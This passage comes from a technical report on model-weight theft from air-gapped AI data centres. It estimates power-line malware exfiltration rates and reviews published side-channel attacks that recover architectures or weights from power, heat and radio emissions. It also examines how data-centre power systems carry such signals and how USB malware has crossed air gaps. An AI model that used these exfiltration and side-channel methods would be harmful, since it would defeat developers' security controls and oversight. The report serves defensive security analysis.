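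Few servers stay in use for even ten years, and AI developers replace their best models much sooner. To send the file within one year, the malware would need about 127,000 bits a second, 127 times the desktop's rate at its own power cable and about 4,450 times NoDE's. Part of the file would probably be of little use, since Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy of a model is worth far less than a whole one.

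Several infected computers could each send a different part of the file. Shao and colleagues calculate that up to 200 could transmit at once if their frequencies never overlapped. Even at this untested maximum, the transfer would take about 22 years.

A much shorter estimate, for a smaller model, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that sending a model of 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years. At 8 bits per weight, the model is $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ bits, about a seventh of the trillion-weight file. The rate illustrates how much hidden traffic MIRI thinks a monitored data centre could tolerate by any route, and was not measured on a power line. The same model would take about 18 years at PowerHammer's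 1,000 bits a second, and about 620 years at NoDE's best rate.

Compression would shorten all these times. Brown and colleagues think an attacker could make a model 16 to 100 times smaller than its 16-bit version. That is 4 to 25 times smaller than the 4-bit file assumed here, so the desktop's 127 years could fall to between 5 and 32 years.

This arithmetic does not apply to a hidden transmitter built for the purpose. MIRI points out that household power-line modems send several megabits a second over mains wiring. At just one megabit a second, the trillion-weight file would take about 46 days.

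## Can power measurements reveal the weights themselves?

Malware can read the file that holds a model's weights, but a passive observer can only record a machine's power use, or the electric and magnetic fields around its chips, and try to infer the numbers the chips were processing.

### Three levels of disclosure

Power measurements most easily reveal that a job is running. A long job can change a machine's power draw by tens or hundreds of watts for hours, so one reading a second is more than enough to detect it. In the experiments in model data centres, measurements from an ordinary outlet were enough to detect a running job.

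With a finer signal, an observer may learn the model's architecture, which for a neural network is the number, type and size of its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights and adds up the products. Some types of layer keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, while others spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the power rises and falls as the model moves from layer to layer. An observer has to follow these changes within a single run, which may last a fraction of a second.

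The values of the weights are far harder to get than the architecture. A description of the architecture can fit on a page, because large models repeat the same few kinds of layer many times, while the weights can fill terabytes. Someone who knows only the architecture still has to train the model. The weights do affect the power, because a chip stores numbers as bits and switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes a little energy. Multiplying by 3 switches different bits from multiplying by 5. But a fast chip takes only about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) per step and carries out thousands of multiplications at once.

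### What one weight adds to the total

A rough calculation shows how little one weight matters to a machine's total power. Suppose an AI chip draws 700 watts and performs $10^{15}$ multiplications a second. Each multiplication then accounts for 0.7 trillionths of a joule. Suppose also that a different weight would change this energy by a tenth. The mains current of the Dell server in the NoDE study took at least 20 milliseconds to follow a change in load, so one distinct reading at the mains covers about 20 milliseconds of work. The chip uses 14 joules in that time, and the weight's share of the change is

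$$\frac{0.07 \times 10^{-12}}{14} = 5 \times 10^{-15},$$

or one part in 200 trillion. A chip may use the same weight many times in 20 milliseconds, on different pieces of text. If it did so a thousand times, and every use changed the energy in the same direction, the change would still be only one part in 200 billion.

Averaging $N$ readings reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose the error in each reading were a millionth of the total power, which is much less noise than a real server has. The weight's effect would still be 200,000 times smaller than the error, so the observer would need about $200{,}000^2$, or 40 billion, readings just to notice it. At 50 readings a second, that would take about 25 years. With eight such chips behind one power supply, it would take 64 times as long.

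An observer could use the same readings to recover many weights, so the 25 years need not be multiplied by a trillion. PowerHammer also showed that some faster detail gets past the capacitors. Even so, the calculation understates the difficulty, because the observer would have to know the data going into each multiplication and find the weight's exact value, which is harder than detecting its effect.

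A sensor close to the chip avoids most of these problems. It sits on the chip's side of the power supply's capacitors, picks up less interference from the rest of the machine, and can record changes from one clock cycle to the next. All the published experiments that recovered weights used such sensors or antennas within about a metre.

### Architecture from power, heat and radio waves

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia and colleagues recorded the magnetic field of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The field weakened sharply whenever the GPU paused between two steps of a network. They could use such recordings to classify the steps and reconstruct how the layers were arranged. The sensor had to be within millimetres of the GPU's power cable, inside the computer's case.

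Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used the power and temperature readings that an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, makes available to any of its users, so they needed no sensor of their own. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model as it ran on the GPU, at about seven readings a second. They trained software on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested whether it could identify the models in the rest. For eight public language models, it picked the correct model family out of four 89 per cent of the time on average. Within the two families with more than one member, it then identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units inside a layer) without error.

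These scores look better than they are because the software chose from a short list. One of the two families had two members, so a guess would have been right half the time, and the other had four. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the software to detect known architectures, and they did not recover any weights. They also let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording, although they expect this to be unnecessary when a model runs continuously. Accuracy fell little when other programs ran on the same GPU.

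A server's mains current can follow power changes slow enough to be captured by seven readings a second, so *Energon* is the best published reason to think that a smoothed power signal could identify a model from a list of known ones. But the GPU's built-in sensor measures only that GPU, while an observer at a socket would see its power mixed with that of the processors, fans and other GPUs. The attack in the study also requires an account on the shared GPU. NVIDIA told the researchers that customers with sensitive work should disable these readings, and that it was considering how much of this information it could safely make available.

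*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, a system that needs neither an account nor a sensor inside the case. The researchers used a radio antenna to pick up emissions from five consumer GPUs in NVIDIA's RTX 3060 to 4060 Ti range. The strength of the emissions varied with the GPU's memory use, which differs between types of layer. They trained their software on 2,560 architectures and tested it on 260 others. Recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average. With the antenna usually a metre away, the software correctly identified the type of layer running during 97.6 per cent of each recording, and got 94.0 per cent of the layer sizes and similar settings right.

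ModelSpy worked through glass, wood and concrete walls, but its accuracy depended on distance. On one GPU, it labelled more than 86 per cent of the recording correctly at five metres and 42 per cent at seven. Xiao and colleagues put the useful range at six metres. When they trained the software on one generation of GPU and tested it on the other, average accuracy fell to 70.5 per cent, so an attacker does best by training on a GPU like the target's. The software also made more mistakes on deep networks. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with about a hundred layers, correcting the recovered layer sequence would take about one edit for every five layers.

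Xiao and colleagues did not try to recover weights. To test the reconstructed architectures, they trained four of them from scratch on the same data as the originals, and all four came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. A thief could do the same only with comparable data and computing power. The researchers tested one GPU at a time and left models spread over several GPUs to future work. Because ModelSpy uses radio waves at several gigahertz, its range does not show how far the same information would travel along a power cable.

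### Why weights are harder to find than encryption keys

Most attempts to recover weights borrow a method from code-breaking called correlation power analysis. Researchers record a chip's power many times as it combines a secret number with known inputs. For each possible value of the secret, they calculate how the power should have varied from one recording to the next, then choose the value whose predictions best match the recordings. The method works well on encryption keys. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most common modern cipher, uses a key of 16 to 32 bytes, and each byte has only 256 possible values.

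Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, argue that neural networks resist this method even when measurement is perfect. They simulated a noiseless sensor that reports exactly how many bits a calculation switches. Fewer than ten recordings were enough to recover an AES key. For a small image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, the recovered values still contained errors after 150,000 recordings.

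Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. A cipher scrambles its data, so a guess that is wrong by one bit soon predicts something quite different, and the right guess stands out. In a neural network, a nearly correct weight gives a nearly correct result, and rounding often makes it identical to the correct one. A calculator that keeps only four digits, for example, gives 1,234 for both 1,234 + 0.3 and 1,234 + 0.4, so the answer doesn't show which number was added. A network adds up hundreds or thousands of products in this way, and the running total tends to grow. Qaiss and colleagues found that the true weight and its nearest neighbour gave the same total about half the time at the second step of a sum, and almost always at the late steps.

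The data also becomes less varied as it passes through the network. A cipher is designed to produce output that looks random, while an image classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to one of a few labels. In the deeper layers, many inputs are zero or close to one another, so each new recording adds little new information. The attacker also has to work from the first layer to the last, because calculating a layer's inputs requires the weights of all the layers before it.

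Qaiss and colleagues found that a thief can make a working copy of a model without recovering every weight exactly, which takes much less. With 5,000 noise-free recordings, they reproduced the eight-layer classifier well enough to match its accuracy of 84 per cent. An 11-layer network took 20,000. For ResNet-18, with 21 layers, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computing cost had passed 5,000 dollars. The researchers conclude that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with depth. They tested only a few small image classifiers, which is too little evidence to estimate the number for a modern language model. But such models are much deeper (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers), and nothing in the results suggests that they would be easier to copy.

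Even a small amount of noise raised the number of recordings needed about a hundredfold. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic level of noise from an earlier experiment on a small GPU. At that level, with 12.24 million recordings, they recovered the exact values of 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer of a trained network and 1.74 per cent in the second.

### Experiments that recovered weights

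Two experiments published in 2026 recovered exact weights, which seems at first to contradict this argument. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used a ChipWhisperer-Lite, a board made for studying power leaks that directly measures the power supply of its own small processor. The processor, an Arm Cortex-M4, ran at 7.37 megahertz and held a network of only 67 weights. The researchers first recorded the board's power use 50,000 times with known weights to learn how it depended on the data. They then recovered one unknown 32-bit weight exactly, succeeding 99 per cent of the time with 171 recordings and every time with 263 or more.

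The conditions were about as easy for an attacker as they could be. The target was the first weight in the first layer, so the researchers knew its input and no running total obscured its effect. The processor was slow, did one operation at a time and carried out each multiplication in software over many clock cycles. It also marked the start of each run with an electrical signal. The success rates were based entirely on recordings of a single weight with the value 1.43. Fillo and colleagues left deeper layers, other networks and other devices to future work.

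Qaiss and colleagues, a separate group, had found in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the first weight in a sum is hard to tell from values such as its half or double, because these differ only in the part of the number that stores the power of two. The measurements on the board support this finding, since the wrong values that came closest to the true weight were its half, its quarter and further divisions by two.

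In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked real GPUs. Their first target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, running a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. They placed an electromagnetic probe over the exposed chip and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, but did not attack the second. The paper gives the average number of recordings as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, both well below the millions that the group's previous method needed.

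This is the strongest result against the pessimistic view, since it covers a whole layer and the Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the computation for large AI models. It also suggests that the noise estimate in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* is too severe for the best current method, because the estimate comes from the group's previous experiment. However, the weights were 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values and are not subject to the same rounding. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer models may be easier to attack and leave the question open. The question matters in practice because some common compressed formats store weights as integers.

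The experiment on the Jetson also relied on choosing the network's inputs, which Horvath and colleagues say will not work against language models. Language models first convert each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker cannot set the numbers that are multiplied by the weights. Three of the five researchers behind *Kraken*, including Horvath, also wrote *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, so some of the people with the best published results on GPUs doubt that the method will extend to whole models.

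In their second experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with a pane of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion weights. The researchers made 2 million recordings and looked for one weight in each of three groups, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. This left 5,106 possible values for each weight. The true value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

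The emissions therefore carried some information about the weights at a distance of one metre, but the experiment did not extract even eight unknown weights in a row. Horvath and colleagues say the attack is not yet practical. They calculate that an attacker who did not know the neighbouring weights might have to test up to $2^{44}$ combinations, about 18 trillion, for every weight. They also point out that some thieves would need far fewer weights. A company may adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and an attacker who has the public model would need only those. This shortcut does not apply to a model that its developer trained from scratch and kept secret.

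In April 2026, before *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* and *Guess My Weight* appeared, Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University surveyed the field for the blog Computer Architecture Today. He concluded that side channels can reveal architectures but cannot reliably recover weights at the scale of a large language model. He expects attackers to do better by collecting coarse facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one has, and then training a copy that behaves the same way. Qaiss and colleagues found some support for this approach, as they needed less data to train the remaining layers when they had already recovered more of them. The attacker would still need suitable training data, and Rakin thinks getting it may be unrealistic if the owner keeps it private.

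### Weights that change during training

All these experiments measured inference, the running of a finished model. None tested whether weights can be recovered during training, when they change at every update, so the effect of training on such an attack can only be deduced.

Training probably makes the attack harder. Correlation power analysis combines thousands or millions of recordings on the assumption that the secret stays the same. A training run changes each weight slightly after every batch of data, so the recordings would reflect different values. The attacker would also have to know what data the model was processing at each moment, which an outsider normally does not.

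Weight updates during training provide incomplete protection, because a single update usually changes a weight very little. The leading digits may stay the same over many updates, especially late in training, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* shows that approximate weights can be good enough. The weights also stay fixed when developers pause training to test the model and when they run the finished model. If they do this work on the machines used for training, an observer would have the conditions of the published experiments part of the time.

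### Claims about secret capabilities

Intelligence agencies may be able to do more than published university research shows. Harris and Harris (2025) argue this in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on how the United States might protect an effort to build AI far beyond human ability. They interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former intelligence officers, and discuss the threat under TEMPEST, the US code name for the study and control of emissions that reveal information.

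The usual counter-argument is that such emanations carry too little data for an attacker to copy the weights but might reveal a decryption key. The results on ciphers and networks support that distinction. An AES key has at most 256 bits, and finding one took fewer than ten recordings in the noise-free simulation. A thief with the key to an encrypted model would still need a copy of the encrypted file, but would not have to recover any weights from power measurements.

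Harris and Harris then suggest that TEMPEST techniques may be far more advanced than most people realise. Asterisks replace the next few lines. When the text resumes, they judge it "plausible" that some hostile states have side-channel attacks that could extract weights directly "under certain conditions", which they do not name. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence, and they cannot tell how much of it is missing because the length of the redacted text is random.

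The only evidence Harris and Harris disclose is a live demonstration in which someone reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model solely from the power use of the hardware running it. The demonstration did not recover the model's weights. It supports the claim that power use can reveal an architecture, but the published academic studies also show this, so it is not evidence of a secret advance. Harris and Harris do not say where the sensor was, how long the measurement took or whether the model came from a list of known ones.

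A state could improve on the published work by building quieter sensors, placing them closer to the chips, making more recordings and spending more on computing. Better sensors would not overcome the rounding and the lack of variety in deep layers, which defeated even a simulated sensor with no noise, but a better mathematical method might. Qaiss and colleagues say that recovering a whole model will take new techniques, but they do not say it is impossible. Recovering weights is therefore more plausible for an attacker with a sensor beside the chip than for one at a distant socket.

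## Does the signal survive the power system of an AI training cluster?

The published measurements of switching noise come from homes, offices and small groups of ordinary servers. None were taken on the wiring of a large AI training cluster, which draws tens or hundreds of megawatts through very different equipment. Engineers have described in detail how such clusters distribute power and how their demand swings from second to second, but whether noise at tens of kilohertz survives can only be extrapolated from how each piece of equipment works.

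### From the rack back to the grid

In NVIDIA's description of today's AI data centres, power arrives at medium voltage, such as 35,000 volts, and a transformer lowers it to about 415 volts. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) conditions it, and distribution units and busways (enclosed metal bars running along the rows) carry it to the racks. Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture* (2026), an NVIDIA white paper, describes the last steps for the company's current racks. Shelves of power supplies convert alternating current (AC) at up to 480 volts to direct current (DC), and a busbar, a thick metal bar, distributes the DC inside the rack at 54 volts.

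The PFC circuits are in the power shelves, so the noise starts there and travels outwards, against the flow of power. A rack's supplies feed the same busbar and normally share its load, so the ripple from any one supply should reflect the demand of the whole rack. In NVIDIA's NVL72 design, a rack holds 72 GPUs. If one GPU went from idle to full power while the others stayed busy, the rack's total demand would change by about 1 per cent. Computers on a shared busbar also lack individual switching frequencies that an observer could use to tell them apart.

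Outside the rack, the noise may spread further than in an ordinary data centre. The transformers that Sen Gupta and colleagues treat as barriers sit in the distribution units and lower 480 volts to 208 or 120. A rack that takes 480 volts directly doesn't need them, so its noise could reach everything up to the next transformer or UPS. But busways are heavy conductors with low impedance, so a given ripple current should produce less voltage along them. Each rack also has four feeds, any three of which can carry its load, and a measurement on one feed would normally capture only part of the rack's current. Only measurements in a working data hall could show the net effect.

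A UPS is a bigger obstacle if it converts all the power that passes through it. *Data Center Power System Emulation and GaN-Based High-Efficiency Rectifier* (Sun, 2022) models a typical data centre with a UPS of this kind. A rectifier with its own power factor correction turns the incoming AC into DC, and an inverter makes new AC for the servers. To get past the UPS, the servers' ripple would have to cross the inverter, the capacitors between the two stages and the rectifier. Very little should survive, although tests on small backup supplies are a poor guide to units of a megawatt or more. Many large UPSs also have an energy-saving mode in which mains power bypasses both converters, which largely removes this barrier.

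The UPS adds its own switching noise. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI data-centre power, puts the switching frequency of the transistors typical of UPS rectifiers at tens of kilohertz, which overlaps the range of server power supplies. An instrument on the grid side of the UPS might therefore pick up noise in the expected band that did not come from any server. That noise could still carry information, because the UPS draws as much power as the racks consume, plus its own losses. If its ripple changes with load, as a server's does, the ripple would follow the total load of all the racks behind the UPS.

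The site's main transformer should weaken whatever high-frequency signal is left, but the capacitance between its windings lets a little through. It does not hide slow changes in power, because it stores almost no energy. When the racks draw more, the grid has to supply more. Only batteries and capacitors can hide a change in demand, and only until they are empty or full.

### Tested servers and AI racks

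The power supplies in an AI rack also differ from those in the published tests. Huntington and Tu describe shelves of about 110 kilowatts, but they specify the components only for a new version with an 800-volt output, which has six supplies of 18.3 kilowatts each. That version builds on the existing 54-volt shelf, so the figures below assume that the older shelf is similar.

| | Islam and Ren | Sen Gupta and colleagues | Current NVIDIA rack |
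|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 13 servers | 10 servers | Up to 330 kW, about 18 supplies |
| Rating of one supply | 350 or 495 W | 300 or 750 W | 18.3 kW |
| Mains feed | Single-phase, 120 V | Single-phase, 120 V | Three-phase, 415 to 480 V |
| Load on one supply | One server | One server | A share of the whole rack |

A single AI power supply can deliver about 12 times the combined power allowance of all the tenants in Islam and Ren's experiment. The office computers in the malware tests were smaller still. A larger supply draws more current and may produce more ripple, but it also has a larger input filter, so its power rating does not show how much noise reaches the wiring.

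A three-phase supply draws power from all three wires at once and uses a different circuit, so its noise may lack the paired spikes that helped Sen Gupta and colleagues recognise each server. It may also switch at a different frequency. Song and colleagues describe a move towards silicon carbide and gallium nitride transistors, which can switch faster than silicon ones. Sun built a gallium nitride PFC circuit for data centres that works in critical conduction mode, where the switching frequency varies. If AI supplies use such designs, some of their noise could be above 150 kHz, where emission limits apply, and it could be spread too thinly across frequencies for the published methods to work.

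### Many similar supplies at once

A cluster that draws 100 megawatts needs more than 5,000 power supplies of 18.3 kilowatts, but they do not all share the same wiring. If one transformer feeds 2 megawatts of racks, it serves about 110 supplies, ten times as many as in the largest test that told individual machines apart.

Separating the signals of 110 identical supplies would be hard. The frequencies of Sen Gupta and colleagues' six Dell servers, which all had the same model of supply, covered a range of 565 Hz. If 110 supplies were spread evenly over that range, neighbours would be about 5 Hz apart. Each Dell supply's frequency moved by about 80 Hz between idle and full load, so every supply would cross the frequencies of about 15 others as its load changed. Sen Gupta and colleagues expect overlaps to be less of a problem in shared data centres, where tenants buy different equipment from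 different makers at different times, but an AI developer tends to fill a hall with one kind of rack.

The overlap hides individual supplies, but not their total. When supplies switch independently, the power of their noise adds up. Suppose that $N$ supplies each contribute noise of power $P$, and that the noise of one supply grows by a fifth when it gets busy. The total then rises by the fraction

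$$\frac{0.2\,P}{N P} = \frac{0.2}{N}.$$

With 110 supplies, that is less than 0.2 per cent. If all of them get busy at the same moment, the total rises by $0.2\,NP/(NP)$, or 20 per cent, however many there are. Islam and Ren saw early signs of this effect with four servers of the same type. The combined noise grew when they switched on more servers and when they made the servers work harder.

In a shared data centre, different customers' jobs rise and fall at different times, so an observer can learn little about any one of them from the total. During a large training run, all the racks may be doing the same job, and an observer could tell from the total when it was running, without separating the supplies. Sen Gupta and colleagues' idea of using matching workloads to deal with overlaps would give nearly the same result for every rack.

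Synchronised training strengthens the power pattern that racks share, but it does not make the weights easier to recover. The weights leave tiny traces in each chip's power draw, which the busbar averages across a whole rack and the shared wiring averages again across many racks.

Even the common pattern might not appear clearly in the switching noise. In a test by Sen Gupta and colleagues, a Dell server responded slowly to sudden load changes. If AI supplies respond as slowly, their noise could show that a job had been running for hours but would blur changes lasting only seconds.

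### Power swings in large training runs

Training proceeds in short steps. In each step, the GPUs process their shares of a batch of data, then exchange results so that all copies of the model receive the same update. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA researchers, reports that a GPU draws close to its maximum rated power while it calculates and can fall almost to its idle level while it exchanges results. Because the GPUs have to wait for one another, these swings happen at the same time across the cluster, and its total demand rises and falls with them.

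Choukse and colleagues recorded these swings during a large job on racks of NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one swing every five seconds to three a second. They say the swings can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre, and hundreds for a large enough job. Power dips for longer when the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that lets training resume after a failure.

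Electricity companies worry about these swings because parts of the grid tend to oscillate at natural frequencies. Long transmission lines can oscillate below 1 Hz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 Hz upwards. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation and damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues cite a faulty generator in Florida whose output varied by about 200 megawatts in January 2019, setting off oscillations in the wider grid. They point out that a large training job could produce bigger swings.

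The training swings are separate from switching noise, although both depend on the cluster's workload. Switching noise near 70 kHz has more than 20,000 times the frequency of the fastest of the main training swings. The swings are changes in the main current, so they pass through transformers, and through a UPS unless its battery makes up the difference. Someone who could see the power readings at the site's grid connection could follow the swings without detecting any noise at tens of kilohertz.

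An observer could use the swings to work out when a run started, how long each step took, and when the run paused or failed. This leak matters to a developer that wants to keep its training schedule secret. The swings could also show whether the cluster was training or running inference. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), training causes repeated fluctuations across a whole facility, while inference does not create similar patterns.

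A training job's power signal reveals almost nothing about the weights. Each step repeats much the same sequence of operations with slightly different numbers, so one step's power curve looks much like the next. The timing depends mainly on the size of the model, the amount of data per step and the speed of the network. Not every oscillation comes from a training job. In a review of instabilities that can arise when power converters interact with their loads and the grid, Song and colleagues list two events in the United States, a 14.7 Hz oscillation at a data centre and one of about 23 Hz on the Texas grid.

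### Smoothing the swings

Operators smooth the swings in power demand to protect the grid, and this also removes some of the information in the signal. A utility may limit how fast a site's demand can change, how much it can vary over short periods, and how much of the variation can fall within a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz.

The quickest remedy is software that runs extra calculations on idle GPUs. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which starts extra matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity drops and stops them when the real work resumes. It slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but it wasted electricity and used many processor cores to check the GPUs every millisecond. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach that the company tested on real training jobs.

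NVIDIA built power smoothing into its GB200 hardware. The operator sets a minimum power and limits how quickly each GPU's power may rise or fall. Choukse and colleagues tested this on real hardware with a simple on-off workload and a minimum of 65 per cent of rated power. They then used their recording from the H100 job to simulate a minimum of 90 per cent, the highest setting available, and found that the cluster would use 10.5 per cent more energy.

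Some variation remains even at the highest setting. The GPUs may briefly exceed their rated power by 10 per cent, so their demand can range from 90 to 110 per cent of that rating. In a cluster whose GPUs have a combined rating of 100 megawatts, demand could swing by 20 megawatts. The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and does not consider the feature a practical long-term solution.

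Energy storage wastes less power. Capacitors or batteries charge while the GPUs exchange results and discharge while they calculate. If a supply's load alternates evenly between two levels that differ by $\Delta P$ watts, $f$ times a second, the storage needed to make its input steady is

$$E = \frac{\Delta P}{4f},$$

because it has to cover half the difference for half of each cycle. Each 18.3-kilowatt supply in NVIDIA's 800-volt design stores 1,200 joules for this purpose. If the load alternated between 6 and 18 kilowatts, full smoothing would take 1,000 joules at 3 Hz, 3,000 at 1 Hz and 15,000 at 0.2 Hz. The built-in storage could therefore flatten the fastest training swings but only reduce the slower ones. Choukse and colleagues simulated a larger store in each rack and recommend combining it with smoothing in the GPUs.

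The same storage should make it harder for malware to send fast signals. NoDE, malware that sends data to another socket in the building, took about 35 milliseconds to send each bit. Choukse and colleagues say that data-centre GPUs allow power peaks of about 50 milliseconds, which should not usually be visible beyond the rack's power supplies. The storage would probably also smooth out much of a load that varied at NoDE's speed. This is an extrapolation, because the storage was not designed to stop data leaks and the published tests used computers without it.

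The location of the storage also matters. Storage on the DC side of the rack's power supplies steadies the load on the PFC circuits, so their noise should change less. A battery at the site's grid connection would keep the swings off the grid, but the wiring inside the building would still carry them. Choukse and colleagues prefer storage in the racks because it also protects the UPSs and distribution units from the swings.

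### The move to 800-volt direct current

In a 2018 study, Islam and Ren suggested that data centres could eliminate the leak by distributing DC, because servers would no longer need PFC circuits. They did not expect the industry to make such a large change soon, but AI has since given it another reason to switch. A one-megawatt rack needs more than 18,000 amperes at 54 volts, and the copper to carry that current takes up a great deal of space. At 800 volts, the rack needs only 1,250 amperes.

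The change will be gradual. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* notes that most existing AI data centres were designed for AC. Huntington and Tu expect AC and DC systems to coexist, and describe three ways to introduce 800 volts. The three differ in where they convert AC to DC, and therefore in where PFC noise arises.

The earliest option puts the conversion in a separate power rack beside the computers, and NVIDIA planned to start production in the third quarter of 2026. The AC wiring still runs to the row, and the power rack contains the same kind of supplies as before. The source of the switching noise moves only a metre or two, so this option probably changes little for an observer on the AC side.

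In the second design, which Huntington and Tu expect no earlier than the third quarter of 2027, a converter of up to 2 megawatts at the end of a row feeds an 800-volt busway above the racks. The converter may consist of many small supplies or one large rectifier derived from UPS equipment. With a single rectifier, the AC side would carry the noise of one device powering the whole row, and no separate signals from the racks.

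The third design converts the power for an entire data hall in blocks of about 4.8 megawatts, in containers outside the building. AC would no longer enter the hall to feed the computing racks, and PFC noise would arise near the site's medium-voltage supply. One version relies mainly on a special transformer that smooths the current without rapid switching, so it might produce much less of this noise. Another version, the solid-state transformer, uses fast electronic switches and a small high-frequency transformer in place of a large conventional one. Song and colleagues list power factor correction among its tasks, so some switching noise could arise closer to the public grid than it does today, though it would reflect only the total load of a block. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of solid-state transformers, which would convert 34,500 volts directly, to arrive towards 2029.

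DC distribution removes the PFC circuits from the racks, but not the switching. In the early designs, each computing rack still has converters that lower 800 volts to 54, and these also draw current in rapid pulses. Several racks on one busway share its impedance, so by Ohm's law their current ripple produces voltage ripple, just as it does on AC wiring. Sen Gupta and colleagues say their method cannot work in a data centre that distributes DC, because it depends on PFC noise, but this does not establish that DC wiring is free of leaks. Huntington and Tu include voltage ripple among the effects that the industry needs to model so that equipment from different manufacturers works together reliably. Keeping workloads secret may require lower ripple than reliable operation does.

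## What does an air gap stop, and what does it leave open?

An air gap stops a thief from logging in remotely, looking around and trying again after a mistake. It also denies malware a fast way to send data out, which matters most for large files. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second could carry that in under seven minutes, while malware sending it over the power line would need more than a century at the published speeds. A password is short enough to send quickly either way.

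The size of the weights also limits how an employee can take them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that draws on 21 security experts, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte-sized file or pass it on in conversation, as they could an algorithm. But an employee can copy all 500 gigabytes to a pocket-sized drive in minutes, so an air gap needs rules about what people may carry in and out.

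An air gap also has to cover every network in the building. Data centres have management networks, which technicians use to restart and repair machines remotely, and IAPS lists them as one way weights could leave. If a management network reaches the internet, the cluster is not air-gapped, even if its main network is isolated.

### How spies have crossed air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks, which spanned about 15 years. Attackers designed all of them for spying, and at least one could also sabotage equipment. Every one used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no confirmed use of the covert physical channels that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. It mentions alleged sightings, but nobody had published an analysis of them that others could check.

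Most of these attacks began on a computer with internet access, which the attackers infected through ordinary means such as an email attachment. The malware hid a copy of itself on any USB drive plugged into that computer. When an employee carried the drive to the isolated network, the copy gathered files and hid them on the drive to be carried back. In rarer cases the attackers used no connected computer, and a collaborator on site appears to have prepared the drive and collected the results. About half of the 17 could only send data out, so the attackers could not give the malware new instructions.

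This record probably leaves out some attacks. Security companies discover most malware through reports that their products send over the internet, and products on an isolated network can't send any. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them. A power-line channel might be even harder to notice, since it would leave no suspicious drive behind. ESET's findings are therefore good evidence that USB drives work, but weaker evidence that attackers have used nothing else.

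Later cases follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from isolated government computers. In June 2026, Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that a virus had spread inside a closed Japanese army network for nearly a year. The army discovered it in February 2025, after a soldier complained of a slow computer. Six of eight drives carried the virus. Infected drives had been in contact with more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

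According to the June report, the army had received the drives during earthquake relief work. A later Japanese report, 三村's *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (2026), gives the findings the army announced in September. One of its members had brought in the infected drive outside official procurement, and the army could not trace its origin. Nobody had checked it for viruses before use, although the rules, according to Newsweek, required a scan on receipt and another during use.

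ESET recommends mostly simple remedies: removing or disabling USB ports, cleaning every drive before it enters the network, blocking programs from running directly off a drive, and regularly scanning isolated machines for malware. These measures also help against a power-line covert channel, because its malware has to enter the network first, but they don't stop an observer who only measures the wiring.

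### When emanations are worth the trouble

Most attackers have easier ways to get data than measuring emanations. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a January Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) judge that ordinary cyberattacks give such good access to data that attackers need emanations only "in the most unique circumstances". The main exception they describe is a foreign intelligence service that wants to collect data passively, without planting malware that the target might discover.

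Their judgement applies less well to an air-gapped cluster than to an ordinary office, because an air gap is meant to block ordinary remote attacks, and an attacker who can't use those easier attacks has more reason to consider difficult ones. But the intrusions in ESET's review suggest that attackers facing an air gap have turned to USB drives and helpers on site before anything more exotic.

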